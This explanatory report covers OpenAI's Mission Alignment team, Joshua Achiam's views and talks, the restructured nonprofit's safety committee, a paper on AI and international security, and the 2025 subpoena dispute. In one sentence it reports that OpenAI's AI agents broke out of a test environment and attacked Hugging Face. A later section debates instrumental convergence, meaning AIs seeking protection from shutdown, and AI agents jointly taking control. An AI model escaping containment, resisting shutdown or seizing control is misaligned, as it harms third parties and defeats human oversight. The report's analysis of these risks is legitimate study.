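Achiam understated the rule by describing it as a permission. The California memorandum requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and forbids them to consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule binds the company's own board as well as the committee. If a profitable new model narrowly passed its tests but the committee was still uneasy about it, directors would have to ignore the revenue. The committee could also halt the release even if the model was below the risk thresholds at which OpenAI's rules would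 stop it.

Achiam went too far, though, when he said that this gave the nonprofit the final authority on how to ensure that the technology is "safe and beneficial for people". The rule covers safety and security, and may well exclude commercial decisions such as what OpenAI charges. On those decisions, the company's directors may balance the mission against profit. The Fletcher School notes that, in public benefit corporations generally, the board decides how to weigh the two. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) singled out lobbying as a gap. It also said that the scope of the committee's powers depended partly on a September 2024 board document that OpenAI had not published.

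Shared directors pose a further difficulty. In October 2025, every member of the nonprofit's board except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. The same person might have to weigh shareholders' returns in one meeting and ignore them in the next. The memorandum requires annual training for such directors, which may help, but Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that even conscientious people acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart.

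A director loyal only to the nonprofit would also face financial pressure. The Foundation will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would value the company at roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would reward the nonprofit for favouring speed over caution. Read strictly, the memorandum should keep that reward from influencing the committee, because the Foundation is itself a stockholder and the committee may not consider stockholders' financial interests. But a director could sincerely believe that more money for curing diseases is part of the mission, and outsiders would not know how much that belief had influenced a decision.

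Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model's release and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence for Achiam's argument, although the committee existed before the restructuring and Kolter did not say when or why it had acted.

Taylor's testimony at the same trial is hard to reconcile with Achiam's description of a nonprofit that has the final say. Taylor said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". As of September 2026, there was no public sign that the committee had its own staff. In July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. It is unknown whether anyone had told the committee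 about the warning signs beforehand.

One weakness, the overlap between the nonprofit's and the company's boards, has since shrunk slightly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026 without joining the company's board. His appointment met a condition of the California deal about six weeks before the deadline. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, it left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards.

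### The critics and Achiam's reply

Not For Private Gain called the restructuring a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, of December 2024, which would have given the nonprofit no control over safety. It considered the committee's powers, the feature Achiam had defended, the most important gain. But the group still judged the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", and its most serious reason concerned what would happen if OpenAI succeeded.

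Under the old structure, OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft had no rights to AGI. The nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell it. If AGI had made OpenAI extremely rich, the profit caps might have sent most of the gain to the nonprofit. The restructuring ended both arrangements, and in exchange the Foundation's stake in the ordinary business grew substantially, from a reported 2 percent or so. The Foundation has probably done well out of the exchange if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but the public may have lost a great deal if OpenAI builds AGI and earns unprecedented profits, which is the case OpenAI wrote its mission for. Outsiders can't calculate the difference because OpenAI has not published the details of the caps or of the additional shares.

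Achiam did not discuss the caps or the reservation of AGI at the Forum. He gave his best-known reply to critics at the end, when an audience member asked about the most common misconceptions. He said that most of the criticism he saw was on Twitter, and that people misunderstood OpenAI's motives because they thought "we just can't mean what we say". "We are in fact totally sincere," he said, adding that after more than eight years at the company he knew many of the people who had made the decisions, and that they wanted to help all of humanity.

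Some critics had questioned OpenAI's motives. Before the restructuring, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the company had turned against regulation, and that the only reasonable explanation was a commitment to profit. Achiam's reply is relevant to that charge, and his long acquaintance with his colleagues gives it some weight. It is still weak evidence, since he was an employee speaking at his employer's event, and Public Citizen had based its case on OpenAI's actions.

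The reply does not answer Not For Private Gain's criticism, which would stand even if everyone at OpenAI were as sincere as Achiam said. Profit caps and a nonprofit's control over AGI are meant for times when well-meaning people are under enormous pressure or have been replaced. Under the new rules, shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, so the people may well change. Achiam's argument about the committee answered part of this criticism, because it described a rule that binds directors whatever their motives, but he had no comparable answer on the caps or on control of AGI.

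In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could meet that test by publishing documents, but not by being sincere. In October 2025 OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Eleven months later Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to publish the board document that sets out what the committee can do.

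## Research and talks on AI's long-term effects

The Mission Alignment team started with some projects from Brundage's AGI Readiness team. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have named them publicly, so we can only guess which they were by comparing the old team's work with what Achiam and his colleagues later published. The two overlap less than one might expect.

### What AGI Readiness left behind

The handover did not include the economic research, because Pamela Mishkin's sub-team went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage's other researchers had published on the effects of language models on society, how governments might regulate the most advanced AI, and compute governance, the use of computing hardware as a point of control for AI policy. Their framework for levels of AI progress may be the work most likely to have been handed over. Brundage hoped that he and OpenAI would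 publish a paper on it "before long", and OpenAI would have needed somebody to finish its share.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage and left after him, described the range of the old team's work more fully in her farewell message. She had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models, digital sentience (whether an AI system could have experiences), and how to govern AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. She called this a "slightly weird kind of policy research" and wrote that she could not see a place to continue it at OpenAI.

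Achiam was already building his team by then, and it would have been the obvious place for Campbell to go if he had taken over her subjects. He may have had no vacancy, or she may have wanted to leave anyway, but her message is fairly good evidence that this research did not move to Mission Alignment. She also reminded her colleagues that OpenAI's mission was not simply to build AGI.

No paper on arXiv, where AI researchers post much of their work, appears to list or thank the Mission Alignment team. This is weak evidence that the team was idle, because OpenAI limited what its staff could publish. Brundage gave those limits as one of his reasons for leaving, saying that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. Achiam's smaller team presumably faced the same reviewers and may have written a good deal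 for internal readers. Outsiders can examine a talk Achiam gave as the team's head and a paper he and Jason Pruet wrote with two colleagues around the time it closed.

### The talk at The Curve

In early October 2025, Achiam gave an invited talk at The Curve, a yearly conference run by the Golden Gate Institute. He wrote in *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age* that he had loosely based the talk on a series of posts from January 2025, which he reprinted there in full. He was head of Mission Alignment in both months.

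The posts begin with a complaint that the world is not taking AI seriously enough. Achiam argued that many arrangements look stable only because of assumptions that AI will "upend or negate". He called these arrangements equilibria, a term economists use for situations that last because nobody involved gains by changing course alone. His examples included domestic and international politics, the efficiency of markets, and people's emotional dependence on one another. He did not explain how any of them would break down. A hypothetical case is a profession whose members can charge high fees because a new competitor needs ten years of training. Once software can do the work and clients realize it, those fees will fall.

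Achiam then predicted the order in which the changes would come. He expected them to begin this decade and to appear first in the prices of goods and labour. Businesses, institutions and countries would next have to change their strategies. Philosophical questions would come last, as people asked what their role was if machines could do everything they cared about. This prediction is probably the most useful part of the posts, because it can be checked. It would be wrong if governments began to threaten one another over AI before wages and prices had moved much. The security paper Achiam co-wrote a year later describes how that might happen.

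He was hopeful about the outcome but not confident. He wrote that the century would be turbulent and that people might fail if they did not face the challenge directly, but that success would bring "unimaginable" prosperity.

The argument is thin because the posts contain no evidence and the claim that AI will affect every part of human life is too broad to test. Achiam made equally broad claims in the abstract for the talk, but he added that the open questions "demand new scholarship and imagination", so he may have been trying to interest researchers in the subject more than to prove anything.

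Achiam gave some of the missing reasoning in a Forum talk in February 2026, by which time he was chief futurist. Markets usually absorb a new technology through creative destruction, in which firms that adopt a better method drive out those that don't. He doubted that this would work well if the changes came very fast, and he thought society should consider new or larger safety nets. He also discussed IBM, which has many of the experts in COBOL, an old programming language that many financial systems still depend on. IBM's share price had apparently dropped by about 10 percent on talk that an AI product could write COBOL. He said investors might have got this backwards, because a firm that customers already trust could use the same tool to do better work.

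He concluded from this that people can adapt to AI only if they have access to it and know how to use it. The conclusion may be right, but it also suited his employer, OpenAI, which sells that access.

Achiam also said that the agricultural revolution took millennia and the industrial revolution centuries, while AI went from producing near-gibberish in 2015 to working on hard research problems in 2025. Industrial cities were filthy and made people ill, but society gradually identified the problem and set new standards, and he hoped it would do the same with AI. The comparison partly weakens his case, because those cities had generations to clean up, and his main point about AI was that it would not allow so much time.

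### The paper on international security

*AI and International Security* (2026) is the most substantial piece of research by anyone linked to the team. Its authors are, in order, Pruet, Makanju, Jonathan Reiber and Achiam. They interviewed 18 people, most of them current or former American security officials. The interviewees included H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, and three senior figures from Los Alamos, the laboratory where Pruet used to work.

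The authors argue that general-purpose technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, a clock made for merchant ships, let sailors work out their longitude, and European navies could soon reach countries that had been beyond their range. The authors expect AI's largest effects on security to be similarly indirect, and they look for them in military science, the resources that make a country powerful, and how well governments can understand one another.

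The paper's example from military science is the nuclear missile submarine, which deters an attack because nobody can find it. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040. The United States plans to use its new Columbia-class submarines until the 2080s, as Laird (2026) points out in a commentary also titled *AI and International Security*. In 2040, before the last of the twelve had gone on its first deployment, the science of finding them would already be about fifty years ahead of what one would now expect at the end of their service.

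The factor of ten is only an assumption. Pruet and colleagues note that Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They contrast this with a warning from the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan that AI might even slow science down. If AI can make good predictions from a flawed theory, scientists may keep using that theory for longer. Pruet and colleagues thought that the case for acceleration was getting stronger but that nobody could yet reliably estimate how much AI would speed science up.

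#### Why uncertainty could be dangerous

The discussion of resources comes closest to showing how uncertainty could itself cause a war. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one leading in AI and the other permanently behind. The trailing country can either wait or attack to cripple its rival's AI. If AI improves gradually as computing power grows, waiting is better, because a war would do it more harm than lagging somewhat. If AI improves abruptly at some threshold and gives the leader a decisive advantage, the trailing country has a much stronger reason to strike first.

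The authors refer readers elsewhere for the game theory, but a simplified version is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability that the weaker country assigns to the abrupt case, *L* its loss if the leader gains a decisive advantage, and *C* the cost of an attack that would certainly prevent this. If it would lose almost nothing by waiting in the gentle case, it does better to attack whenever

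*pL* > *C*.

If *L* is a hundred times *C*, a suspicion of just over 1 percent is enough, so a country could start a war over a threshold that does not exist.

The paper gives another reason why abrupt change is more plausible, which is that some moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. Suppose a plan to reroute military supplies fails at the eighth step. A country whose AI can reliably plan only six steps ahead will fall into this trap, and an opponent who can plan ten steps ahead can set it deliberately. A modest gain in computing power, enough to plan eight steps ahead instead of seven, could then suddenly make a large difference.

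Achiam made a chess version of this argument at the Forum, saying that a program that sees ten moves ahead will probably always beat one that sees five. In the newsletter that introduced his new role, he also named the effects of letting AI think for longer as a major focus of his work with Pruet. He may therefore have written some of this part of the paper, though the authors do not say who wrote what.

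They suggest that governments track two quantities. National Inference Compute would measure how fast a country can produce AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency would measure how long computing power takes to become available after a government decides to take it over for a national purpose. A country might have a lot of computing power spread among private companies and still be slow to use it in a crisis.

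The last part of the analysis considers how AI might uncover secrets. An AI might infer roughly what a cabinet had discussed from research on how people behave, without any spying. It might also rediscover a classified technique from physics or mathematics. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature, which shows that anyone clever enough can discover at least some technical secrets. If an AI made such a discovery inside a data centre, the other side might see no sign of it.

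#### From uncertainty to false stability

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, introduced the paper in the same newsletter. She took its main point to be that the wide uncertainty about AI's effects on security is "itself a source of strategic risk". The authors use the term "false stability" for a situation in which governments put off expensive changes because experts disagree, and the delay seems prudent until a new capability arrives and leaves no time to respond. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Pentagon's AI centre, told the authors that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

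The authors write that the range of respectable opinion about AI is so wide as to be "unhelpful". Uncertainty is common with new technologies, and people also disagree about hypersonic missiles, but nobody seriously debates whether such missiles will let small groups undermine states.

The paper makes a good case that uncertainty can be dangerous, but its remedy, that AI companies and researchers should reduce the uncertainty, is less convincing. In the inequality above, strong evidence that AI improves gently would lower *p* and calm the weaker country, but strong evidence of a threshold would raise *p* and might provoke the attack. When discussing secrets, Pruet and colleagues admit that a better understanding of a rival can encourage aggression and that it is hard to know when revealing a hidden capability is stabilising, but they do not apply the point to their own research programme.

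All 18 interviewees came from American institutions, but the argument depends heavily on how leaders in other countries, who may believe they are behind, would react to the same uncertainty.

Baker went further than the paper, which proposed a large, coordinated research effort and avoided predictions about timing. She warned that governments that wait for certainty may lose time to competitors who are "learning by doing", which is close to advising them to adopt AI sooner. Several interviewees worried about slow adoption. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the armed forces to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. But OpenAI would profit from faster adoption, and the paper's analysis does not show that faster adoption would make a war less likely.

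#### Who deserves the credit

OpenAI credited the paper to Achiam's new role, and Baker called it "Josh's paper", but Pruet probably led the work. Pruet's name comes first and Achiam's last, and Laird describes the authors as "led by Jason Pruet". Laird's account does contain an error, since it counts OpenAI's chief economist, Chatterji, as an author when Chatterji was one of the people interviewed for the paper.

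Achiam and Pruet must have done much of the work on the paper while the team existed, rather than in Achiam's new role. The paper is dated 6 February 2026, five days before Achiam's announcement, and its eighteen interviews and bibliography of about a hundred works would have taken months. Platformer reported that February that OpenAI had disbanded the team "in recent weeks". Achiam had counted the paper's subject among his main concerns as head of the team.

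It seems fair to credit the team with a large share in the paper, through Pruet and Achiam, but not to call it a team publication. Its authors give their affiliation only as OpenAI. They thank nine colleagues at the company by name and do not mention Mission Alignment. Nothing public places Anna Makanju or Reiber on the team.

The authors also mention that OpenAI had started a conference series to build a research community around the major challenges of the next century. The series would have suited the team well, and the San Francisco meeting that Achiam opened in June 2026 may have been part of it, but OpenAI has not said who started the series. The talk at The Curve is easier to attribute, since Achiam presented it as his own attempt to make sense of the coming decades and mentioned no colleagues.

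### Achiam's view of the danger, and a critic's

The talk and the paper are mostly about what people and governments will do with AI that works. Neither contains much about AI that escapes human control, which comes up in the paper mainly in summaries of other people's work. Achiam's choice of subjects fits his view of the risks. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz examined that view in October 2024, going through several years of Achiam's posts and disagreeing with many of them.

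Mowshowitz wrote that Achiam clearly believed a misaligned AGI could do great harm, and had often objected when sceptics dismissed the idea altogether. But Achiam thought the worst outcomes were very unlikely. He had put the chance that misaligned AGI would kill everyone by 2032 at about one in a million, and had suggested that people who gave such an outcome even a 5 percent chance were not thinking clearly. Over a hundred years, he would say only that the risk was much less than 100 percent, which Mowshowitz noted is compatible with quite a pessimistic view.

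Mowshowitz objected that nobody understands AI reliably enough to support the one-in-a-million figure. Simple arithmetic supports his objection. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that Achiam's whole picture of AI was wrong, and a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2032 in that case, that alone would make the risk one in a hundred thousand, ten times Achiam's estimate. Mowshowitz conceded that the figure covered only the physical death of all humans by that date. The world could be on an irreversible path to disaster in 2032 with everyone still alive, and Achiam had not given odds on that.

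They also disagreed about where to begin. Achiam preferred to ask how likely each proposed disaster was. Mowshowitz replied that this method in effect counts every disaster nobody has thought of as a good outcome. He believed that good outcomes are possible but that people will have to engineer them. Much of the rest of the dispute follows from this disagreement over whether things go well by default, since people who think they do will want to hear what specifically could go wrong, while those who don't will want to see a plan.

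In 2021 Achiam thought AI developers could make AI safe by adapting the best safety practices of other industries. Mowshowitz agreed that such practices were necessary and better than what most AI companies did, and he thought it was valuable to have someone at OpenAI who believed in them. He did not expect them to be enough, because AI could go wrong in a much broader range of ways than other industries could.

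Achiam and Mowshowitz disagreed more about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any ambitious goal will tend to seek things like money, influence and protection from being switched off, because these help achieve nearly any goal. Achiam argued against the strongest version of this idea. Mowshowitz granted that designers could in principle constrain a goal so heavily that seeking power no longer helped. But he wrote that people who pursue large goals constantly take on subgoals they would not otherwise want, and that existing models had already shown similar behaviour. He would be astonished if highly capable AI almost never did the same.

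Achiam assumed that people would hand power to AI systems even if advised not to, and he wanted to plan for that by giving the systems well-defined jobs. Mowshowitz agreed with the assumption but thought customers would instead pay for general agents that advance their owners' interests against everyone else's. Achiam expected such agents to collaborate enthusiastically. Mowshowitz asked how collaboration among all of them would differ from the AIs taking control together.

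Of the smaller disagreements between Mowshowitz and Achiam, the most relevant to the team's research was about superweapons. Mowshowitz agreed that an obedient AI might help people build one, as in Achiam's old post, but wrote that he would happily accept that risk if humanity otherwise had AI under control. He saw the difficult part as over by that point, while Achiam thought the trouble might only be starting, which is a good reason to study submarines, deterrence and the incentives of rival states.

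Mowshowitz was hopeful about further discussion after their exchanges, but Achiam does not seem to have published a reply. A reader asked him how likely a violent AI takeover would be if AGI did arrive by 2032. The question matters because a very low estimate could come from doubting that AGI will arrive so soon or from thinking that it will be safe when it does.

Achiam's later statements make the first way harder to defend. At the Forum in February 2026 he said that AI was already "pretty close" to what people had historically meant by AGI. He cited measurements by METR, which evaluates AI models, of the longest task that a model can complete about half the time. That length was then five to ten hours and was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate it would reach one to three working weeks within two years. Achiam expected people to realise in hindsight that they had crossed the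 threshold, without being able to say exactly when.

By August 2026 Achiam thought AGI might already have arrived. In a podcast, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*, Achiam and Jaffee (2026) discussed why society may have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it, and why the biggest changes may come gradually rather than all at once. By "gradually" he seems to have meant that there would be no single day on which everything changed, rather than that change would be slow, since he had called the pace "breakneck" at the Forum. If he still held to his figure of one in a million, he would have needed to believe that AGI was safe, not just far away.

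## The team's influence inside OpenAI

Altman had asked Achiam to get OpenAI's culture right, which is hard to do without some power over other people's decisions. For that, Achiam would have needed formal authority to approve or block decisions, access to the people who made them, or at least the freedom to object openly and keep his job. There is fairly good evidence that he had access to OpenAI's leaders, and in one clear case he criticised the company in public and stayed. There is almost no evidence that he or his team could block anything.

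### Reporting to Altman

At first, Achiam reported directly to Altman, as did the heads of research, product and security, so he could take a problem to the chief executive without first persuading a manager. But while Mark Chen, who ran research, could also tell researchers what to do, Achiam could change a launch or a lobbying letter only by persuading whoever was in charge of it or getting Altman to overrule them. It is unknown how much time Altman gave him, and Altman had hoped to spend less time on non-technical matters.

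OpenAI does not seem to have announced any later change to this reporting line, but the arrangement may not have lasted. The company had more than 3,000 employees by late November 2025, according to The Information, nearly twice as many as when Achiam was setting up his team, and companies that grow so fast usually add layers of management. Platformer counted seven people on the team at the end, or roughly one in 430 employees. A team that small can hardly change a culture by talking to everyone, so it would have depended heavily on Altman's support.

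OpenAI later placed a comparable team lower in its hierarchy. In *That Untravell'd World*, Ball (2026) announced that he was joining the company to lead Strategic Futures, a small new team reporting to Kwon. Its task is to "shape frontier AI policy within the company", on subjects such as catastrophic risk and AI that improves itself. This does not suggest that Achiam ever reported to Kwon. Ball's assignment is more definite than anything Altman wrote about Mission Alignment, and a definite assignment may help a team get more done than a higher rank would.

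### The supposed right to review products

When Achiam announced his resignation in July 2026, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that his move to chief futurist had taken him away from front-line product safety, and that he no longer had the right to review new products before launch. A day later, the Chinese technology site Leiphone cited unnamed Silicon Valley analysts as saying he had already lost his veto over the company's business. If either report is right, Achiam had much more power as head of Mission Alignment than any official description of the job suggests.

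Both claims are probably wrong. Yicai gave no source for its claim, and the two outlets disagree about what Achiam lost, since a right to review a product may only allow someone to comment on it while others decide. They published a day apart about the same resignation and may have relied on the same rumour. Neither gave an example of Achiam reviewing, delaying or blocking anything. Yicai also listed Murati, the former chief technology officer, among departed experts in technical safety and alignment, so it was using those terms loosely.

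Data Phoenix quoted OpenAI describing the team as a support function, which suggests it had no right of review. OpenAI had some reason to play down a team it was closing, but Achiam did not claim such a right either. When he told the OpenAI Forum how the company decides on releases, he attributed the decision to the Safety and Security Committee and described no role for himself.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. Their teams handled guardrails and evaluations, preparedness for severe risks, alignment, the rules for how models should behave, and investigations. Kolter also discussed the closures of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, and said that other teams were doing some of their research. Lopatto and Field did not report any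 mention of Mission Alignment. OpenAI had already closed that team, so it would not be expected among the current ones, but it might well have come up in the testimony about closed safety teams if it had once reviewed products before launch.

Achiam may still have seen some products early. Somebody who reports to the chief executive will hear about launches and can give his opinion, and a journalist might describe this as a right. But colleagues could ignore his opinion if a launch was running late and everyone wanted to ship, whereas a formal right would have let him insist on being heard.

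### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

A dispute in October 2025 reveals more about Achiam's position. That August, a sheriff's deputy had served Nathan Calvin at his home with a subpoena (a legal demand for documents) from OpenAI. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, which OpenAI also subpoenaed. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, wrote that Calvin and his wife were just sitting down to dinner when the deputy came.

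Encode had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against the company, and worked on SB 53, a California bill requiring developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. OpenAI's lawyers made nine requests. Several concerned Musk, but others sought the names of all Encode's funders and everything it had on OpenAI's governance and on SB 53, which was still under debate. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI got subpoenas, according to an NBC News report cited by Futurism.

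Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 before telling his story on X on 10 October. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Achiam replied with a thread that began, "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career I will say ..."

Mowshowitz reprinted the thread in his newsletter post *OpenAI #15*. Achiam wrote that he had lately been describing his role as something like a "public advocate", so he would be remiss if he kept quiet. He commended Calvin for speaking up but did not give his own opinion of SB 53. He granted that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but said OpenAI could fight him using what was already public. He did not want the company to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

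Achiam compared the affair with what he considered OpenAI's worst crisis so far, over agreements that kept departing employees from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had exposed the agreements and the threats to people's shares that came with them. Achiam called him "genuinely heroic" and said he had been reassured when OpenAI admitted the mistake and corrected it. He concluded that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to be going after "the little guy". He offered the thread as pushback because he thought the dangerous use of power grew out of "many small choices that are all borderline but get no pushback".

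"Public advocate" is a more independent description of Achiam's job than any OpenAI published. It suggests that he represented the public's interests within the company. OpenAI's biography of him later that month said he was helping to define and evangelise the mission, which means speaking to the public on OpenAI's behalf. He may have been doing both. But he wrote that all the views in the thread were his own, and no other member of the team is known to have joined him, so the thread should not count as an act of the team.

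#### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon defended the subpoenas in two posts. In the first, he wrote that Encode had been among the first outside groups to side with Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, which raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode. He called subpoenas routine in litigation and said the law firm's usual contractor had arranged the deputy's visit and phoned Calvin beforehand. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how the bill could fit with other standards. According to Goldman, OpenAI had asked the governor's office to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements.

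This explains the questions about Musk reasonably well, but not the demand for everything on SB 53. In his second post, Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard language, which the two sides' lawyers then narrow down. Even if so, a nonprofit with three employees still has to find a lawyer to do that. Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, pointed out that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. He added that three other subpoenaed groups had filed no brief in the case, and that all four groups had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with several of them on the Not For Private Gain letter, so he was not neutral.

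Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this. But he found it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, rather than setting out to harass anyone. If so, someone working on culture across the company might have been expected to catch the mistake. Achiam may not have known about the requests beforehand, or he may have objected privately and lost. Either way, his rank did not give him enough influence to stop them.

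#### What happened afterwards

Kwon did not apologize. He wrote that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered but that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit for gathering evidence, was closed. Encode had refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the refusal. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* described Achiam's thread as "some pushback from within OpenAI", but Kwon's posts show no sign that the thread changed the company's position. OpenAI may have given its lawyers new instructions later without announcing them.

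Achiam kept his job, and twenty days after the thread he and Kwon appeared together at the OpenAI Forum to explain the restructuring that the subpoenaed groups had opposed. OpenAI closed his team early the next year, but nobody has produced evidence that it did so because of the thread, and the company gave him a new title and later called him as a witness.

Some readers thought Achiam's fear for his career reflected badly on OpenAI. Mowshowitz disagreed, since employers can reasonably expect staff not to air disputes in public without permission, but he still thought Achiam had taken a real risk. Kwon wrote that employees were free to express their views on regulation even when they disagreed with the company, as they had over SB 1047, an earlier California bill. But that freedom may not have covered Achiam's criticism of the company's conduct in a lawsuit. Some organisations give an ombudsman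 a fixed term so that he can criticise them safely, but Achiam evidently did not think his post gave him such protection.

### His testimony in Musk v. Altman

OpenAI called Achiam to testify on 13 May 2026, the last day of testimony in Musk's suit. Musk claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had turned a charity into a way to enrich insiders. Achiam described a staff meeting in February 2018, when OpenAI had around 50 or 60 employees and he had worked there full-time for about two months. According to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, Musk told the meeting that he was leaving the board because Tesla would be recruiting the same engineers for its own AI work. He was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against Google's DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own.

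Achiam objected that racing towards AGI was unsafe when so little was known about it. The television station KTVU's *Live updates* quoted him as saying that Musk's proposal had seemed "obviously unsafe and reckless". He testified that Musk then "snapped and called me a jackass". Musk had denied this in his own testimony, but conceded that he might have said something like "don't be a jackass". The American Bazaar (2026) reported that the judge declined to admit as evidence the golden donkey trophy that Achiam's colleagues gave him afterwards.

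In 2018, a new employee could evidently confront a co-founder and get a trophy for it. But Musk was already leaving, so colleagues risked little by siding with Achiam, and OpenAI was small enough for almost everyone to attend the same meeting. The story is evidence of the culture Achiam was asked to look after six years later, not of his influence by then, when the company was many times larger.

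He also called his work as chief futurist "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI". None of the four outlets reported any testimony about the Mission Alignment job. Musk's lawyers might have been expected to ask why OpenAI had closed the team if it was committed to its mission. They may have asked without anyone reporting it, since the journalists focused more on the trophy.

Local News Matters reported that Achiam, under cross-examination, called the value of his OpenAI shares substantial and did not know the exact figure, but agreed that it was more than $10 million. KTVU put his stake at more than $50 million, while Lopatto and Field wrote that he had millions of dollars in shares and had already sold some for more than $10 million. One of these reporters may have confused the shares he held with those he had sold.

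The shares matter because Achiam stood to gain if OpenAI prospered, and he had told the jury that the company was deeply committed to safety and its mission. He had the same financial interest as head of Mission Alignment, when he might have had to argue for something that would cost shareholders money. But he had already made millions from his shares, so he could better afford to lose his job, and that may have made the October thread easier to write.

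On 18 May, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

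## How the press described the team when it closed

Platformer broke the news of the closure in February 2026. On 12 February, Panda covered it for Business Today and Çıtak (2026) covered it for the technology site Dataconomy, in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*. Data Phoenix also ran a short report. All three credited Platformer, so they do not independently confirm its story, and readers need to know the source of anything they added.

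| Report | Sources it credits | Team size | The team's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platformer | Its own reporting | Seven | To promote OpenAI's mission |
| Panda | Platformer, OpenAI, Achiam's post | Six or seven | To keep AI models safe, trustworthy and in line with human values |
| Çıtak | Platformer, an OpenAI spokesperson, Achiam's post | Six or seven | To communicate the company's goals, and to ensure that AGI development follows human intent |
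| Data Phoenix | Platformer, an OpenAI spokesperson, Achiam's post | Six to seven | To communicate the mission and AI's impact, and to keep internal operations consistent with the mission |

The difference in reported size is probably trivial. Panda credited "six or seven" to Platformer, which had written that OpenAI moved the team's "seven employees" elsewhere. The counts may differ because of Achiam, who led the team but took a new title instead of joining another team. One reporter could have counted him and another left him out. Either way, the team was small compared with Superalignment, which had about 25 people when OpenAI closed it and reassigned them, according to Fortune (2024). But seven people are enough for a research project, so the team's size alone doesn't show whether it did research.

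Two of the later reports contain errors. Çıtak wrote that OpenAI disbanded the team "on Wednesday", the day of Achiam's post, but Platformer had reported that the closure happened "in recent weeks". Panda wrote that Achiam, as chief futurist, would ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but Achiam had written only that he wanted to support that mission "by studying how the world will change". This second kind of error could easily lead a reporter to describe a team that promoted a mission as one that kept models safe.

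Data Phoenix has the best record of OpenAI's own description of the team, which the company called "a support function" for explaining its mission and AI's effects to staff and outsiders. A spokesperson said the team's members had moved to different roles doing similar work, but did not say which roles. OpenAI attributed the change to routine reorganising at a fast-moving company.

Platformer's verb, "promote", is close to this. The column opens with a disclosure that its author's boyfriend works at Anthropic, so the author had no obvious reason to make OpenAI's decision look harmless. But Platformer may have taken its description of the team's purpose from OpenAI, in which case their agreement is weak evidence.

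### The separate Alignment team

Panda's description matches, almost word for word, a job advertisement for OpenAI's separate Alignment team, in which OpenAI says the team works to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Panda lists the same three qualities in the same order and leaves out only "consistently". The description doesn't match Platformer's account of the Mission Alignment team's purpose or anything in Achiam's post.

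Çıtak's report matches a different part of the same paragraph. It says that Mission Alignment was meant to ensure that AGI development follows human intent "in adversarial or high-stakes scenarios". OpenAI's advertisement says that the Alignment team develops methods for making AI follow human intent in many scenarios, "including those that are adversarial or high-stakes". Two such matches from neighbouring sentences are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

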